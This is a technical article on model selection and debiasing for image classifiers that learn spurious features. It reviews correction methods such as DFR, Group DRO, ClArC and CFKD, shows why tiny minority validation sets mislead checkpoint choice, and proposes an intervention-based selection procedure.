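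The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset for up to 300 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
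| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The score of 97.5% on symmetric Squares means 195 right answers out of 200. The validation scores for the separate groups imply that the network got 195 of the 196 majority pictures right and all four minority pictures wrong. A classifier that used only the background would get 196 right. A checkpoint that classified pictures by the square, and was right 97% of the time in every group, would get about 194 right, fewer than the checkpoint the researchers kept.

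On symmetric Camelyon17, the network with the highest validation accuracy of the nine had the third-lowest average group accuracy on the test set. Its only two validation errors were on the two validation pictures in one minority group.

Accuracy on the training pictures did not reveal the bias either. Seven of the nine networks scored 100% on every group in the training set, because they had memorised the few minority pictures. The bias was weaker on the Blond task, probably because gender is harder to recognise than the brightness of a background.

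### Correcting the selected models

Delzer and Bender then applied five corrections to these networks. Three were Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on balanced data, projective ClArC (P-ClArC), and RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to the artefact's direction. The other two work as follows:

- Group DRO continues training and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
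- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each picture until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then labels the edited picture. If the teacher finds that the true class is still the same, the network responded to something irrelevant, and the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.

The table shows how many points each correction added to average group accuracy on the test set. All the methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

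| Task | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
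| Camelyon17, symmetric | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD gave the best result in six of the nine cases, but it could draw on knowledge that the biased images did not contain, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. It also failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers inspected the edited tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong.

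DFR's balanced set came from the training set and usually contained only 32 pictures, eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, the balanced set had 372 pictures, the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that held-out pictures would probably have helped DFR, but they used training pictures so that every method had the same data.

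Average group accuracy can also rise while worst group accuracy falls. On symmetric Blond, DFR raised the average by 0.4 points but lowered worst group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

### Where clustering failed to supply group labels

In practice an engineer seldom has group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. This worked almost perfectly on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, the researchers identified 30 pictures as belonging to a minority group that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 had the right label. They obtained no usable labels for asymmetric Smiling or for either version of Blond, and usable labels for only one of the two classes in symmetric Camelyon17. (Their text lists symmetric Smiling among the omitted cases, but their tables report it and leave out the asymmetric version, so the text appears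 to contain a slip.)

Some clusters reflected other features. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few images from one hospital. In Blond, it often grouped images by background colour. Both correlations arose by chance when the researchers selected a small number of images.

Automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels. The researchers had to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and outline the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

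Corrections usually worked less well with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. RR-ClArC reached 57.0% on symmetric Smiling, compared with 68.7% with true labels. On Follicles it reached 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. But on symmetric Squares it did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Such a large difference suggests that chance strongly affected which network the researchers selected.

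### Choosing on two pictures

For every method except CFKD, the researchers chose among corrected networks by average group accuracy on the validation set. In the symmetric datasets, each minority group had two validation pictures, so misclassifying one of them lowered ordinary accuracy by half a point but average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

Suppose one network is right on 50% of a minority group and another is right on 80%. An engineer tests both on two pictures:

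| Pictures right | Chance for the 50% network | Chance for the 80% network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |

The worse network scores higher if it gets one picture right and the better one gets none (0.50 × 0.04 = 2%), or if it gets both right and the better one does not (0.25 × 0.36 = 9%). Together these cases make up 11% of draws, and the two networks tie in another 33%. An engineer who breaks ties with a coin flip would choose the worse network about 28% of the time.

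This calculation assumes that the two networks make their mistakes independently. If the worse network is right only on pictures that the better one also gets right, it can never score higher, but the two tie in 49% of draws. The engineer would then choose wrongly about 25% of the time, so the assumption makes little difference.

More pictures help quickly:

| Minority pictures | Worse network wins | Tie |
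|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If a minority group makes up 1% of the data, as in the symmetric datasets, an engineer needs about 5,000 validation pictures to have 50 from that group. Telling apart two networks that differ by less than 30 points would require more.

The problem gets worse as the number of candidates grows. A badly biased network that is right on 10% of a minority group has a 1% chance of getting both of the group's pictures right. If an engineer tries 100 settings and each produces such a network, the chance that at least one scores 100% on the group is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, assuming independent errors. With five settings, it is about 5%.

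The results fit this account. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings, including the choice of layer, and the researchers searched them extensively. Group DRO has few settings, and its results were more consistent. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, projecting after layer 1 gave the highest validation scores, but projecting after layer 6 gave the highest test scores. On Follicles, the P-ClArC network with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test set. Another network that differed only in how the researchers calculated the artefact's direction would have reached 81.1%.

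For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender compared the 20 networks with the best validation scores. On symmetric Squares, validation scores were too high but followed the same trend as test scores. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, test scores varied widely among networks with similar validation scores. One of the 20 would have done about as well as the best network chosen with true labels, but it could not be identified from the validation scores. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, Delzer and Bender considered selecting by validation score no better than choosing at random.

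### Group accuracy and worst-class accuracy

With enough labelled pictures, group accuracy is still the most direct way to choose. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study, cites a drop of over 20% in worst group test accuracy when researchers choose by average validation accuracy instead. Methods that train without group labels often still depend on them for this choice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst group accuracy to choose the best checkpoint of every method it compared. Such results show what a method can achieve when someone has already identified the spurious feature and labelled the validation set.

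When group labels are missing, *Change is Hard* and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) both fall back on worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the network handles worst. Whether this helps depends on how the spurious feature is distributed. In Delzer and Bender's asymmetric datasets, a classifier that used only the spurious feature would get 50% of one class right and 98% of the other, so worst-class accuracy would expose it. In the symmetric datasets, it would get 98% of each class right, and worst-class accuracy would be as misleading as ordinary accuracy.

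### Choosing on data from another source

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways to choose a network that has to work on pictures from a new source. They used seven image collections, each with pictures from several sources, and nine training methods. In total they trained 45,900 networks. Each time, they held back one source for the final test and trained on the others. These are the test results for ordinary training:

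| What the choice uses | Average of seven collections | Coloured digits only |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training sources | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Each training source left out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% |
| Pictures from the test source | 68.9% | 58.5% |

In the second method, an engineer leaves out each source in turn, trains a network on the others, tests it on the missing source and averages the scores. This method gave worse results than the first, although it seems a better test of how a network will do on a new source. The coloured digits, a collection in which the link between colour and label differs from source to source, account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that with only two training sources, leaving one out greatly reduces the training data.

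Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third way of choosing valid for benchmarking, because it uses the test source. They include it to see how much better a choice could be, and they limit it to 20 evaluations on the test source per training method, all at final checkpoints. The way of choosing mattered most for invariant risk minimization, a training method designed to find features that predict the label equally well in every source. On the coloured digits, it scored 51.8% with the first way of choosing and 70.2% with the third.

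A more practical option is to choose the model using images from a separate source that supplies neither training nor test images. *OoD-Bench* did this, partly because the standard version of Camelyon17 includes such a set. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also set aside one environment only for model selection. In some of its experiments, that environment had a spurious correlation whose strength was between those in the training and test environments.

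Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every method of choosing a model rests on an assumption about how future data will relate to the training data, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. For an artefact, the assumption is that it is less strongly linked to the label in data from the new source. This was true of the side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, but not of patient positioning.

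If the link is weaker, the two kinds of accuracy may move in opposite directions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and Lin, 2022) reports cases in which networks that did better on data from the training source did worse on data from elsewhere. In these cases, choosing by accuracy on the training source will miss the networks that do best on data from elsewhere.

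### Inferring the groups

An engineer without group labels can try to infer them from a network's behaviour. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs the training pictures and flags every one whose predicted label changes. These are likely to be minority pictures, because a fully trained network has to memorise many of those one by one, and blurring destroys the details it memorised. The network classifies majority pictures by a simple rule, such as the type of background, that still works after blurring.

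On the 4,795 training pictures of Waterbirds, the method flagged about 70% of each minority group but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority groups are much larger, only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures (36.6%) were from minority groups. Kumar then retrained the network with equal weight on flagged and unflagged pictures of each class.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst group accuracy |
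|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Balanced with inferred groups | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Balanced with true groups | 92.3% | 85.8% |

The result comes from one dataset and one random seed, without a comparison with rival methods. Kumar used the groups for retraining, but a rough calculation suggests that they could also help in choosing a checkpoint. In the watermark example, checkpoint A scores 94% on both groups, while checkpoint B scores 97% on the majority group and 40% on the minority group. If 36.6% of a flagged set are minority pictures, A should score 94% on it and B about 76%. The 18-point gap would be easy to see, even though most of the flagged pictures are from the majority group.

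However, this assumes that the flagged pictures are typical of their groups, and blurring probably picks out the harder ones. A bigger obstacle is that the method relies on memorisation, and a network has not memorised its validation pictures. Flagging training pictures wouldn't help, because a fully trained network may get them all right. The engineer would need to show that blurring also separates the groups in held-out pictures, which Kumar did not test.

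### Choosing from explanations

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, suggest that when several models are equally good, it can be wise to choose the one that uses more relevant concepts. They compared a logistic regression and a random forest (a model built from many decision trees), both 87% accurate, on photographs that people had labelled with 64 concepts. For "cat", the forest gave more weight to tails, torsos and legs, and the regression to eyes. For "chair", the forest was more sensitive to leather than the data justified.

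They apply similar reasoning to a ResNet-18 fine-tuned with two different optimizers, AdamW and SGD. The AdamW network scored 60.26% and the SGD network scored 58.46%, but they consider SGD more suitable because the AdamW network gave too much weight to "leg" and too little to "engine" when it predicted motorbikes. Evidence about one class seems a weak reason to give up 1.8 points of accuracy.

A more basic problem with their measure is that it doesn't change any concept in the pictures. One version takes the pictures that have a concept and computes the share that the model assigns to a class. Another takes the pictures assigned to the class and computes the share that have the concept. Both depend only on the model's answers, so two models that give the same answers get the same scores, even if one relies on the horse and the other on the watermark. The measure can help when models disagree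 on many pictures, but it cannot distinguish models whose answers match, which is when accuracy is least informative.

People can also choose a model by looking at explanations directly. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested this with language models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. Their good model was BERT, fine-tuned for the task, and their medium one was a smaller version that scored about 20 points lower. They trained the poor one to follow the useless rule of selecting the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears.

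For each of 120 questions, participants saw the words that mattered most to two models and decided which model would do better in real use. The 48 participants made 1,440 judgements. The table shows how often they chose the good model. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good against poor | 89% | 95% |
| Good against medium | 85% | 52% |

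Both methods exposed the useless rule. In a related experiment, participants correctly predicted the poor model's answers 16% of the time without explanations, 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with gradients. But with integrated gradients, they could not tell the good model from the medium one. They complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of their comments on this comparison, compared with about 15% with gradients.

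González and colleagues attribute the contrast to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems plausible. Participants could easily reject a model that highlighted absurd words, but had more trouble choosing when both models seemed roughly sensible. The participants were online workers, and the researchers leave open whether engineers would do better. They note that integrated gradients might describe the models more faithfully but still be less useful to non-experts. Two checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy are likely to be harder to tell apart than models whose accuracy differs by 20 points, unless one relies on something as conspicuous as a watermark.

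CFKD's use of explanations depends less on a person's impression. Its feedback accuracy is the share of edited pictures on which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A low share means irrelevant edits often change the network's prediction. Because this measure needs no group labels, Delzer and Bender used it to decide how long to fine-tune with CFKD. However, it requires a reliable teacher and realistic edits, and both are hard to check in a field such as tissue analysis.

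Stopping when explanations stabilise is a poor alternative, because they can settle on the artefact.

### A procedure for a known artefact

An engineer who suspects a particular artefact can combine accuracy with an intervention test:

1. Find the highest validation accuracy and keep every checkpoint within one standard error of it.
2. Measure how much each of these checkpoints relies on the artefact, with the same edits to the same pictures.
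3. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest reliance.
4. Confirm the choice on pictures that played no part in the first three steps.

Statisticians use a similar rule to choose the size of a decision tree, taking the simplest tree within one standard error of the best. Here we choose the model or checkpoint with the lowest reliance instead of the simplest one.

Suppose the engineer saved checkpoints at epochs 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of a run, with A from epoch 10 and B from epoch 20. B has the highest validation accuracy, 94.15% on 10,000 pictures, with a standard error of 0.23 points, so the cut-off, one standard error lower, is 93.92%. To measure reliance on the watermark, the engineer pastes it into 1,000 clean pictures without a horse and records the average rise in the network's probability for "horse". Pasting in a plain patch of the same size shows how much of the rise comes from the disturbance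 alone. The figures are invented.

| Epoch | Validation accuracy | Above the cut-off? | Rise from watermark (points) | Rise from plain patch (points) | Reliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.20% | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (A) | 94.00% | Yes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 94.08% | Yes | 21 | 2 | 19 |
| 20 (B) | 94.15% | Yes | 58 | 2 | 56 |
| 25 | 93.95% | Yes | 49 | 1 | 48 |

The engineer chooses epoch 10, although its validation accuracy is 0.15 points lower than epoch 15's. If the watermark's effect varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average is about one point, so the gap between 2 and 19 is far too large to be chance. If epoch 15 had scored 3 instead of 19, the two would have been practically tied, and the engineer could have chosen epoch 15 for its higher accuracy.

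For the last step, the engineer collects 200 new minority pictures, from another source if possible. Half are horses without a watermark, and half are other pictures with one. Before the test, the engineer decides that the checkpoint must get at least 90% right. A network with a true accuracy of 94% on such pictures will score below 90% only about 1% of the time. The epoch 20 checkpoint, with an accuracy of 40% on such pictures, would get about 80 right.

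If the chosen checkpoint fails, the engineer can't use the same 200 pictures to confirm the next one, because they would then be part of the choice. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats extra accuracy gained by choosing on test data as possible information leakage. It recommends testing on several sources, because a choice is less likely to fit all of them by accident.

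### Where the procedure fails

The accuracy cut-off works only if the artefact adds little to validation accuracy. Suppose the watermark agreed with the label in every validation picture. B would score 97% and A 94%, a gap of about 18 standard errors, and the first step would exclude A. It would also exclude A if the validation set were very large, because even the original gap of 0.15 points would then exceed one standard error. The engineer should decide how much accuracy would be worth losing, say three points, and use that as the cut-off whenever it is wider than one standard error.

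There may also be no good checkpoint to choose. If a network learns the bias within the first epoch, every checkpoint above the cut-off may rely heavily on the watermark, and even the lowest score could be 40 points. The engineer therefore needs an upper limit on reliance as well as a ranking. If no checkpoint meets that limit, the engineer should correct the network or collect better data.

The reliance scores can mislead if some checkpoints are less confident than others. A network whose probabilities all stay close to 50% will respond weakly to both the watermark and the horse. Measuring the effect of removing the horse from the same kind of picture would reveal this weak response. A checkpoint with 5 points of reliance on the watermark and 10 on the horse is more worrying than one with 8 on the watermark and 80 on the horse.

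An unknown artefact is a more serious problem. Suppose the network relies little on the watermark but heavily on a scanner's colour cast at epoch 10, and the reverse at epoch 15. An engineer who tests only the watermark will choose epoch 10 and may end up with the more biased network. This could easily happen, since the black bar in Camelyon17 and the background colours in Blond appeared in datasets that researchers had designed around one known spurious feature. Testing on pictures from another source is the best protection, provided the unknown artefact no longer correlates with the label there.

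The measure also becomes less trustworthy the more an engineer selects for it. Suppose 100 networks all have a true reliance of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of one point. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 7.5 on average, so the network with that score will look better than it is. Measuring that network again on new pictures corrects this particular error, because the second score will average 10.

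They do not help if the selection has favoured networks that ignore only the tested edit. Suppose an engineer always pastes the same opaque watermark into the lower left corner and adjusts the training until the score is low. The resulting network may ignore that exact mark but still respond to a fainter one or one in another corner. The confirmation set should therefore include versions of the artefact that the engineer did not use for tuning.
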